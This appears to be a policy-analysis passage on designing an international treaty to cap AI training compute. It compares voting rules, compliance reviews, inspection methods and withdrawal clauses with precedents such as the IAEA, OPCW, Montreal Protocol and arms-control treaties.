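In the 2025 debates on several pesticides, some governments opposed listing on grounds other than protecting their own exporters. They said that listing acted as an indirect ban because private certification schemes excluded listed chemicals, according to the draft report of the Rotterdam Convention (2025). Other governments cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affected pesticide prices or trade. Observers added that the main certifiers already treated the proposed chemicals as hazardous. Under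 a consensus rule, opponents can block a listing even if they do not persuade the other governments.

Supporters have tried to get around the veto. In 2023 they proposed a new annex for chemicals that the conference had failed to list, with the trade rules applying only to countries that ratified it. Even this proposal needed a three-quarters majority, and it narrowly failed. In 2025 Kazakhstan, by contrast, proposed letting the conference drop any item it had not settled after three ordinary meetings. This could have let a small group block a chemical and then end discussion of it, but Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal.

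A veto does not always last. The parties agreed in 2017 that the pesticide carbosulfan met the criteria, failed to list it at four meetings and then listed it without opposition in 2025. They also listed a concentrated form of the pesticide fenthion ten years after agreeing that it qualified. But an AI treaty could not wait that long. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, an eight-year delay like carbosulfan's would let developers use more than 6,500 times as much effective computation under the same cap.

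### The American rejection of the health amendments

Making rules without each state's express approval also has drawbacks. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's conference of member states, amended the International Health Regulations. The amendments added a higher alert level, called a "pandemic emergency", and committed governments to fairer access to medical products. The new rules would bind any state that did not reject them by 19 July 2025.

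The United States rejected the amendments the day before the deadline. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in a joint statement that the amendments would expand WHO's role in emergencies and interfere with the country's right to set its own health policy. They called the wording vague and feared it would direct responses towards political aims such as solidarity instead of fast action. They also complained that the public had too little say and that the amendments did nothing to make WHO less susceptible to political influence, notably from China. They pointed out that the amendments would have bound the United States without a rejection, even though it was leaving WHO.

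Some of this criticism overstated the change, since WHO's emergency recommendations remained advice. The United States had also helped negotiate the amendments under President Biden, and the Assembly had adopted them by consensus, so no one had outvoted it. But the amendments would take effect for any state that did not object, so a new government could present them as imposed by foreigners, and it could easily reject them.

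The opt-out limited the damage, since the amendments still took effect for most other countries in September 2025 while the United States kept the older rules. An AI treaty would lose much more if the United States opted out of a lower compute cap, because the cap would then not cover a large share of the world's biggest training runs.

### Decisions that American courts will not enforce

A government can also vote for an international decision that its own courts refuse to enforce. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency's methyl bromide rules for 2005 allowed too much new production. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to exempt some uses on certain conditions, including that users draw on existing stocks.

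The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group. It treated the parties' decisions as political commitments that other governments could enforce only through negotiation. The court reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress would have given an international body the power to make American law, which would raise serious constitutional questions.

The ruling concerned decisions about exemptions, not adjustments to the Protocol's limits. The Clean Air Act, the American law that implements the treaty, defines the Protocol as including adjustments the parties adopt. Congress had therefore referred to future adjustments but said nothing similar about the conditions on exemptions.

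An AI treaty could ask its parties to pass a law of this kind, prohibiting training above whatever cap was in force under the treaty. An American developer might still challenge the law on the constitutional grounds that the court raised. It would be safer for an American regulator to adopt each new cap under powers from Congress, because the courts would then have an ordinary national rule to enforce. However, the regulator could delay a new cap or refuse to issue it.

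### Who can block and who can be outvoted

Which states are likely to lose depends on the voting rule. Suppose the parties to an AI treaty are 30 developed and 70 developing countries, and the technical body proposes lowering the cap on training from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

In the first version of the vote, China and 71 other states support the change, while the United States and 27 others oppose it. Only 12 of the 30 developed countries are in favour. In the second version, the United States, China and 38 other states support the change, but 60 oppose it.

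A treaty could also weight votes by computing power. The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by economic size. The United States holds about 16.5 per cent of the Fund's votes, enough to block decisions that need an 85 per cent majority. For this example, the United States has half the votes under the treaty, China has a fifth and the other 98 parties share the rest.

The 15-member council in the table follows MIRI's book draft, in which the five permanent members have no veto. Nine members support the change in each version. They include China in the first version and all five permanent members in the second. The table also shows the two-state council from the coalition draft and the same 15-member council with vetoes.

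| Voting rule | Who can block | Who can be outvoted | US against, 72 states in favour | US and China in favour, 60 states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Any party | Nobody | Fails | Fails |
| One state, one vote, with a two-thirds majority | Any 34 parties | Any party | Passes | Fails |
| Double majority, as in the Montreal Protocol | Any 34 parties, or half of either group | Any party | Fails | Fails |
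| Votes weighted by computing power, with a two-thirds majority | The US alone, or China with nearly half of the smaller states' votes | Any party except the US | Fails | Passes |
| Council of 15 without vetoes | Eight members | Any member | Passes | Passes |
| Council of 15 with vetoes | Any permanent member, or eight members | Any elected member | Fails | Passes |
| Two-state council | The US or China | Neither member | Fails | Passes |

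The parties without a council seat have no vote, so a council can adopt a cap that 60 of the 100 parties oppose. Giving every state an equal vote would prevent this, but it would also let countries without large data centres impose a limit on the United States. If the United States then refused to comply, the cap would cover only half the computing power in this example.

A failed vote does more harm in the version where the United States opposes the lower cap. When the United States and China want a lower cap and most other states do not, both governments can still apply it to their own companies. That would cover 70 per cent of the computing power in the example, though developers could move training runs elsewhere. When the United States opposes the change, no other government can apply the lower cap to American training runs. Rules that protect the leading AI states from being outvoted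 are therefore a greater obstacle to lowering a cap quickly than rules that protect everyone else.

The Montreal double majority protects developed countries as a group, many of which have no leading AI companies. An AI treaty could instead require a majority of the ten states with the most computing power as well as two thirds of all parties. The lower cap in the first version could then pass despite American opposition, but only if six of these ten states supported it, and their own companies would also have much to lose. The United States might still refuse to join on these terms.

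### Which countries get a seat

Middle powers and developing countries argue that they should have a say in limits on AI because the limits would apply to them and because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. LaForge and Orr want middle powers, as they prepare for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, to agree on a shared safety agenda and on limits that no developer may cross.

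Developing countries may also want different things from an AI treaty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) observes that discussions in the Global South have concentrated more on AI's uses for development than on its dangers. It suggests that these countries' weak representation may help explain why international initiatives focus more on risks. A council without these countries could set a strict cap and give little thought to exemptions for medicine or farming.

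The opposing claim is that only states with frontier AI (the most capable models) can make limits work. Finland and Kenya can vote for a lower cap, but they cannot stop a training run in Texas. The Carnegie Endowment accepts that some tasks may be feasible only for small coalitions of states that have AI capabilities or can act quickly. A treaty that let other countries overrule the United States would probably lose US participation before the first vote. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI during the same week as the 22 countries' declaration, according to Aguirre.

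This claim is strongest for the largest training runs, which few countries can host. It is weaker for the other limits in MIRI's drafts. A company or university in almost any country could own a cluster of 16 advanced chips, and only that country's government could require them to declare it. The same is true of further training of already released models. If the leading states lowered their caps, developers would also have a stronger reason to move to countries that had no part in the decision.

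Countries without frontier AI might accept less than an equal vote. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from those states acting without restraint. Countries without frontier AI would probably still expect something in return, as developing countries did when they obtained money and extra time under the Montreal Protocol. An AI treaty could offer them access to approved models, help with inspections and a vote on exemptions, even if the leading AI states kept more control over the cap.

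States could join a different organisation if the treaty offered them too little. The Carnegie Endowment warns that dissatisfied governments may create alternative bodies that undermine existing ones, particularly when strategic adversaries are involved. The China-backed WAICO could become such an alternative if its members later gave it the power to set limits.

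## How standing bodies review compliance

A government may accept a treaty body's right to set a compute threshold and still fail to apply the threshold. It may be cheating, or its regulator may lack the staff to inspect data centres. A body that reviews compliance has to discover the failure, decide whether it is a breach, and get the state to correct it. Scholars disagree about whether getting states to correct breaches requires punishment.

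### Two theories of compliance

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty obligations and rarely plan to break them. They blamed most breaches on other causes. A treaty may be so ambiguous that two governments honestly read it differently. A government may lack the money, staff or control over its own companies that it needs to comply. Some obligations take years to carry out, so a state can fall behind while still trying to meet them. Because punishment solves none of these problems, Chayes and Chayes preferred regular reports, talks about what the rules mean, and technical and financial help.

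George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that the good record of compliance proves little, because governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. The paper calls a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from what states would have done without it. A state gains more by cheating on a deep treaty while the others comply, so deterring it takes a heavier punishment.

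Cheating is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a country would gain $1 billion by secretly exceeding a loose compute cap and $10 billion by exceeding a strict one. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a penalty of just over $2 billion would deter cheating on the loose cap, but deterring it on the strict cap would take more than $20 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent would reduce the penalty required for the strict cap to about $11 billion.

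The two theories are hard to test against each other because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. The theories may also apply to different states. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a deep commitment for the United States and China. It would require almost nothing of a country without large data centres, but that country might struggle to find every cluster of 16 chips on its territory.

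### Nuclear safeguards and Iraq

Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors compare the records with the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency's benchmark is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb.

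If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't resolve a discrepancy, the director general takes it to the Board of Governors, where 35 states decide by majority whether the inspected country has complied. The Board must report a breach to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA has no authority to intervene itself, as *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out, so enforcement depends heavily on what the great powers want.

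This system missed a large secret enrichment programme in Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but they seldom looked beyond what it declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered the programme, part of which was at Tuwaitha itself.

In May 1997 the Board approved the model for an Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places that hold no declared material, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is a separate agreement that each state can decline. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

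### The Board's finding on Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns nuclear material and activities at three undeclared sites. Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium there, and Iran gave no technically credible explanation for them. The agency concluded that the sites had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, while Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

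The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the agency could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons in Iran, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Five resolutions since 2020 had already asked Iran to cooperate.

The Board voted on Iran again in November 2025 and twice in 2026. The table combines diplomats' accounts of the first vote in AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) with figures from JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

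| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance but postpones the report to the Security Council | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demands information on enriched uranium and the bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

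Russia and China voted against every resolution for which these accounts name the opponents. Support for action grew while inspectors' access shrank. DW reported that Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site. Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, to the agency the same day, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States later joined the attacks.

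Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met, according to the IAEA (2025). Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran and the IAEA had agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed facilities, but that Iran cancelled it after the November resolution. A second war began in February 2026.

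By November 2026 inspectors had still not seen the new plant, and the agency did not know its exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency also could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent before the war. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

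The attacks make it impossible to say how Iran would have responded to the finding alone. Its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied that the agency saw no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

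Those four governments also described the report to the Security Council as a mandatory step that the Board had put off for more than a year. The Board wanted to give Iran time to cooperate, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. But the dispute was hardly about ambiguity or lack of capacity, since the Board had repeatedly told Iran what information it wanted. The threat of Security Council action was also weak. After an earlier report in 2006, the council ordered Iran to stop some nuclear work and then imposed sanctions, which helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. But in 2026 the Arms Control Association thought action unlikely because Russia and China could veto it.

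An AI treaty that copied this procedure could have the same trouble with a country that a permanent member protected, and more trouble with a permanent member itself. Iran's case also shows that a compliance vote can leave the body with less information, because a state that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to let inspectors return.

### Challenge inspections and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it easier to start an inspection. Any party that suspects another of violating the treaty can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

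MIRI's book draft reverses the chemical weapons rule by requiring a majority of its 15-member council to approve a challenge inspection. A suspected state could therefore keep inspectors out if eight members voted against the inspection, whereas it would need twelve opposing votes if the chemical weapons rule applied to the same council.

The drafters may have wanted to stop governments from using inspections to spy on rivals' companies. The chemical industry also has secrets, which the convention protects by limiting what inspectors see at the site. That seems the better solution for AI, where a delay could give a developer time to finish a training run and erase its records. If the general veto in MIRI's coalition draft also covers inspections, the United States or China could block any inspection of its own data centres.

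However, the easier rule has never been used, because no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that requests one may have to reveal intelligence, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not use formal challenges against a violator backed by a great power. For AI, the paper proposes that unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

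Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but chemical attacks continued. A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for several of them. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's protector, vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. In response, the convention's parties voted the following June to let the OPCW identify attackers itself.

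In April 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office. Syria remained bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

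This was the first suspension in the convention's history, four years after the attacks. The parties had shown that they could act despite a veto in the Security Council, first by naming the attacker and then by imposing their own penalty. But losing the right to vote at the OPCW is a very small penalty for a government compared with what it hopes to gain in a civil war. Wasil notes that Russia's position in the Security Council blocked anything stronger.

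### Late reports and illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol's compliance system is much closer to what Chayes and Chayes recommend. Each party reports every year how much of each controlled substance it produced, imported and exported. If a country reports consumption of 130 tonnes against a limit of 100, the secretariat first asks for an explanation, since the figure may be a mistake or fall under an exemption. If the excess is real, the case goes to the ten-party Implementation Committee. The committee asks the country for a plan with yearly targets, such as 115 tonnes next year and 100 the year after, and recommends the plan to the meeting of all parties. A country that reports late or not at all goes through the same procedure.

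A state can also report its own noncompliance. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. The parties supported international funding for its phase-out but allowed it to export CFCs only to a few former Soviet states. Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000. Lack of money was a large part of its problem, and conditional help solved it.

The system works less well when a country's figures are wrong. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The scientists had noticed that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected, at about half the earlier rate.

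A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using stations in South Korea and Japan that measure air blowing in from the mainland. They estimated that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. By 2019, worldwide emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their average before the increase. Most of the remaining emissions leak from old foam and equipment.

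The Implementation Committee played little part in discovering the CFC-11 emissions, because it works mainly from the figures that governments submit. Scientists outside the compliance system needed more than five years to notice and confirm them. They succeeded because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and anyone with the right instruments can measure it, whereas a secret training run produces no comparable signal.

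### Aviation audits

ICAO examines whether states properly supervise their airlines, airports and aircraft. Its auditors ask a standard list of questions on matters such as laws, inspectors' training and pilot licensing. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO publishes each state's score, and the world average was about 70 per cent in the mid-2020s.

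A low score usually leads to a plan for corrections. If auditors find an immediate danger that the government does not fix in time, ICAO announces a significant safety concern. It did so for Thailand in June 2015, after finding that Thai authorities had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by some Thai carriers. Thailand reorganised its aviation authority and inspected its airlines again, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

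As with the FATF's evaluations, other countries provided much of the pressure. But aviation authorities also stood to gain from better supervision, because passengers avoid unsafe airlines. An AI treaty body could use similar audits to identify which national regulators needed help. The audits would be less useful for detecting a government that supervised its companies competently but had decided to help one of them cheat.

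### What inspectors could check in AI

A technical body could inspect chips, the buildings that house them and records of the computations run on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and divides inspection into three tasks. It considers whether the tasks are technically possible, but not political objections to them.

| Task | Main methods | Effect of a lower compute threshold |
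|---|---|---|
| Stop monitored chips from being misused | Inspectors, cameras, repeating parts of declared work, cutting the power | Costs rise because more sites matter |
| Keep new chips under control | Tracking chips from the factory to a monitored site | Smuggling enough chips becomes easier |
| Find chips that nobody has declared | Satellites, sales records, power use, whistleblowers | Eventually becomes impossible |

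New chips are the easiest to follow, because three companies make nearly all the specialised memory they need and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Two of the eight proposals contain no method for finding hidden chips.

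Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the power used by 10,000 H100 chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a site that size can reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. A site with 1,000 chips, which a satellite could easily miss, would need about a month. MIRI wants governments to monitor clusters of just over 16 chips, some 600 times smaller than the smallest sites satellites can reliably spot. Inspectors would have to find these clusters through sales records and informants.

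In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could start soon by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Future chips could prove their approximate location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Governments would then need fewer inspection visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

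Inspectors also have to know what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a data centre keeps a register of all its work, and inspectors check enough of it to show that the unchecked chip time is too short for a prohibited run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at the speed assumed above, so inspectors must account for more than 90 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule one out.

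Even 92 per cent may not be enough, because a developer could complete the run by linking two such data centres, each with 576,000 unexplained chip-hours. Unexplained time also adds up from month to month. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, the chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a finished model's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. They think this needs only small changes to existing technology, but most of the other methods they examined would take years to develop.

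### Lessons from earlier inspection treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in a database of arms-control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The database covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases. For example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Treaties with more parties use an international organisation's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, almost ten times as often as two-state treaties do.

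They conclude that an AI treaty with many parties needs its own inspectorate, since hundreds of states could hardly organise inspections of each other, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The figures support this only in part, because more than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did not use such inspectors, and the percentages show what negotiators chose rather than how well it worked. An agreement mainly between the United States and China might do better with mutual inspections, at least at first. MIRI's coalition draft would use both kinds of inspector.

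International inspectors rely on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The nuclear test-ban organisation, for instance, has 337 facilities worldwide that monitor for explosions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore suggest continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with visits when something looks wrong.

The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and similar means of surveillance, and all ten come from bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI treaty could also include such a clause, because governments will watch each other's data centres in any case.

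### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Some of the IAEA's advantages come from the material it inspects. The agency found uranium particles in Iran from work that had ended many years before. Computation leaves no such residue, and a developer can erase the records of a training run. The finished model can be carried out of the building on a few storage drives and copied any number of times, so inspectors could not recover it by later seizing every chip.

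Nuclear material is also easier to classify than AI chips. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, and weapons need about 90 per cent, so a measurement can show that a country has enriched uranium far beyond ordinary civilian needs. The same AI chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, so finding them shows much less about how they are being used.

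The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fairly stable, and the IAEA has used the same threshold for decades. By contrast, a cluster of AI chips too small to matter today could matter within a few years as training methods improve. Inspectors would then have to find and monitor many more sites with the same staff. Recruiting more inspectors would be expensive, since senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, against $80,000 to $130,000 for inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW.

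The greatest difference is how quickly a breach must be dealt with. The Board took 15 months to report Iran after finding it in breach, and the OPCW's members took four years to suspend Syria. A developer with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's cap before a council had read the inspectors' first report. The people at the data centre would therefore need authority to cut the power as soon as they saw an undeclared run, and the council would decide later who was to blame.

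## Review dates, expiry dates and withdrawal

A state that objects to an inspection or a new limit can leave the treaty or let it expire, and treaties set dates and notice periods that govern both. A review date requires the parties to meet and discuss how the treaty is working, but the treaty continues unchanged if they agree on nothing. An expiry date ends the treaty unless the parties renew it. A notice period keeps a state bound for a set time after it announces that it is leaving.

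Suppose an AI treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect on 1 January 2028, with reviews every three years, a ten-year term and 12 months' notice for withdrawal. The parties must meet in January 2031, and if they disagree, the cap stays the same. If they cannot agree on renewal by January 2038, the cap expires. A government that gives notice of withdrawal on 1 March 2030 must keep its companies below the cap until 1 March 2031.

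Negotiators can also leave out a withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then allows a state to leave only if every party consents, if the parties originally meant to permit withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives one likely example, a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But people planning AI treaties already foresee that possibility, so a government might struggle to rely on this rule. Negotiators who want to allow withdrawal should therefore include an explicit clause.

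### Why a limited term can allow a deeper commitment

Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a treaty with a limited term is often a more believable promise than a permanent one, because governments cannot predict who will gain or lose from an agreement.

Suppose a compute cap could cost a country up to $20 billion a year. If the country joins for five years, it risks up to $100 billion before it can renegotiate. The cost of a permanent treaty has no fixed limit, so the government may accept a stricter cap for five years than it would accept permanently.

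Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which raised and steadied coffee prices by giving each exporting country a quota, which also determined its voting rights. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A limited term settled the dispute, because every country could accept the quotas for a few years and then bargain again. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 one. The United States, which joined to support Latin American economies during the Cold War, would probably have refused a permanent cartel. She suggests that these temporary agreements required much larger changes in behaviour than the permanent UN convention against racial discrimination.

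In her random sample of 234 agreements, 60 per cent dealt with highly uncertain conditions, and negotiators were more likely to limit the duration of these agreements. Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states also limited duration more often when they were more averse to risk. These results describe what negotiators chose and do not prove that the agreements would have failed without an expiry date.

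An AI treaty would have a distribution problem much like the one over coffee. A country whose companies are catching up would not want to make today's voting rights permanent. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up more when it accepts a treaty that is hard to leave. China might therefore demand a larger role in return for a long commitment, or prefer a short one.

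Renegotiation helps only if governments have learned something by the time they meet. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos shows that limiting an agreement's duration becomes less valuable when unrelated events make the agreement's effects hard to see. After five years under a compute cap, governments would know a good deal about what it had cost their companies, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a disaster would have happened without it.

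Renegotiation of the coffee agreements failed in 1989, when members could not agree on new quotas. They suspended the quota system, and coffee prices fell sharply. The members could in principle have restored the quotas later, but if a compute cap lapsed and a developer built a dangerous superintelligence, a new agreement would come too late. This risk is the best reason for the unlimited duration in both of MIRI's drafts, though it persuades only governments that already take the danger seriously.

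### What happened to the arms-control treaties

The treaties in the table limited or banned weapons. The two START treaties covered American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against such weapons.

| Treaty | Duration | Review | Renewal rule | Notice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | A conference after eight years, on technical developments | Continued unless a party gave notice | Two years, ending the treaty for all | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
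| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Every five years | One conference, deciding by majority | Three months | Extended indefinitely in 1995 |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Every five years | None needed | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | About every five years | None needed | Three months | Nobody has withdrawn |
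| START (1991) | 15 years | No fixed review | Five-year extensions by agreement | Six months | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years | No fixed review | One extension of up to five years, by agreement | Three months | Extended in 2021, expired in February 2026 |

Finke gives different figures for two of these treaties, stating that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires six months' notice and that Japan gave notice under the naval treaty at the end of a 24-year period. Japan in fact gave notice less than 13 years after signing, shortly before the last date that allowed the treaty to end in 1936.

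The Non-Proliferation Treaty was given an expiry date because reviews alone were not enough for some governments. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, the first American draft of 1965 and the first Soviet draft of 1967 both provided for a permanent treaty. The United States assumed that review conferences would satisfy opponents of permanence, but its European allies, worried about their security and economies, insisted on a 25-year term.

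The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's original 25-year term gave countries without nuclear weapons something to bargain with. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent without a vote, as part of a package that included stronger reviews and a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996. Countries without nuclear weapons could then no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. Of the next five review conferences, those of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The treaty remained in force each time, which is the advantage of a review over an expiry date. But the failed conferences gave the nuclear powers little reason to make concessions.

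The renewal rule mattered as much as the expiry date. A majority could extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty for every party, so no single government could end it by refusing. Extending New START required both Washington and Moscow to agree, and they did so only days before the treaty was first due to expire in 2021. The treaty allowed no second extension, so keeping its limits in force after February 2026 would have required a new treaty. When the earlier START treaty expired, about 14 months passed before New START took effect.

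An expiry date also encourages parties to prepare for the end of the restrictions. Britain laid down two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the Washington treaty ended. Finke expects AI developers to behave the same way if they think governments will not renew a cap. They could build data centres, collect training data and test their software while obeying the treaty, then start a much larger training run as soon as it expired. To prevent this, the treaty would have to restrict the preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. Companies would also know when to lobby governments against renewal.

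Finke nevertheless recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension, to give governments time to agree on conditions for relaxing the cap. If they could not agree on an extension, the agreement would end by default. He suggests that negotiators could let a smaller group of states decide to move to the next phase. Without such a rule, a government that wanted the cap to end could refuse every proposal.

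### How long a state should have to wait before leaving

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains that states are more willing to join a treaty if they can withdraw when circumstances change, and that a long notice period reassures them that others will not leave suddenly. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Helfer warns that if withdrawal is too easy, states will leave as soon as the rules become inconvenient. If it is too hard, they may refuse to join, or stay in the treaty and break it.

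Governments use withdrawal clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, though they involved only 191 of the 5,416 treaties he examined. Some governments gave notice mainly to gain influence. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and rejoined each after it changed its behaviour. A leading AI state could likewise threaten to withdraw unless the cap is raised.

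Treaties most often require six or 12 months' notice of withdrawal. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 142 treaties, about 60 per cent of which had an exit clause. According to Helfer, it found longer notice periods in treaties that states are tempted to break while others comply. A treaty capping compute would belong in this group.

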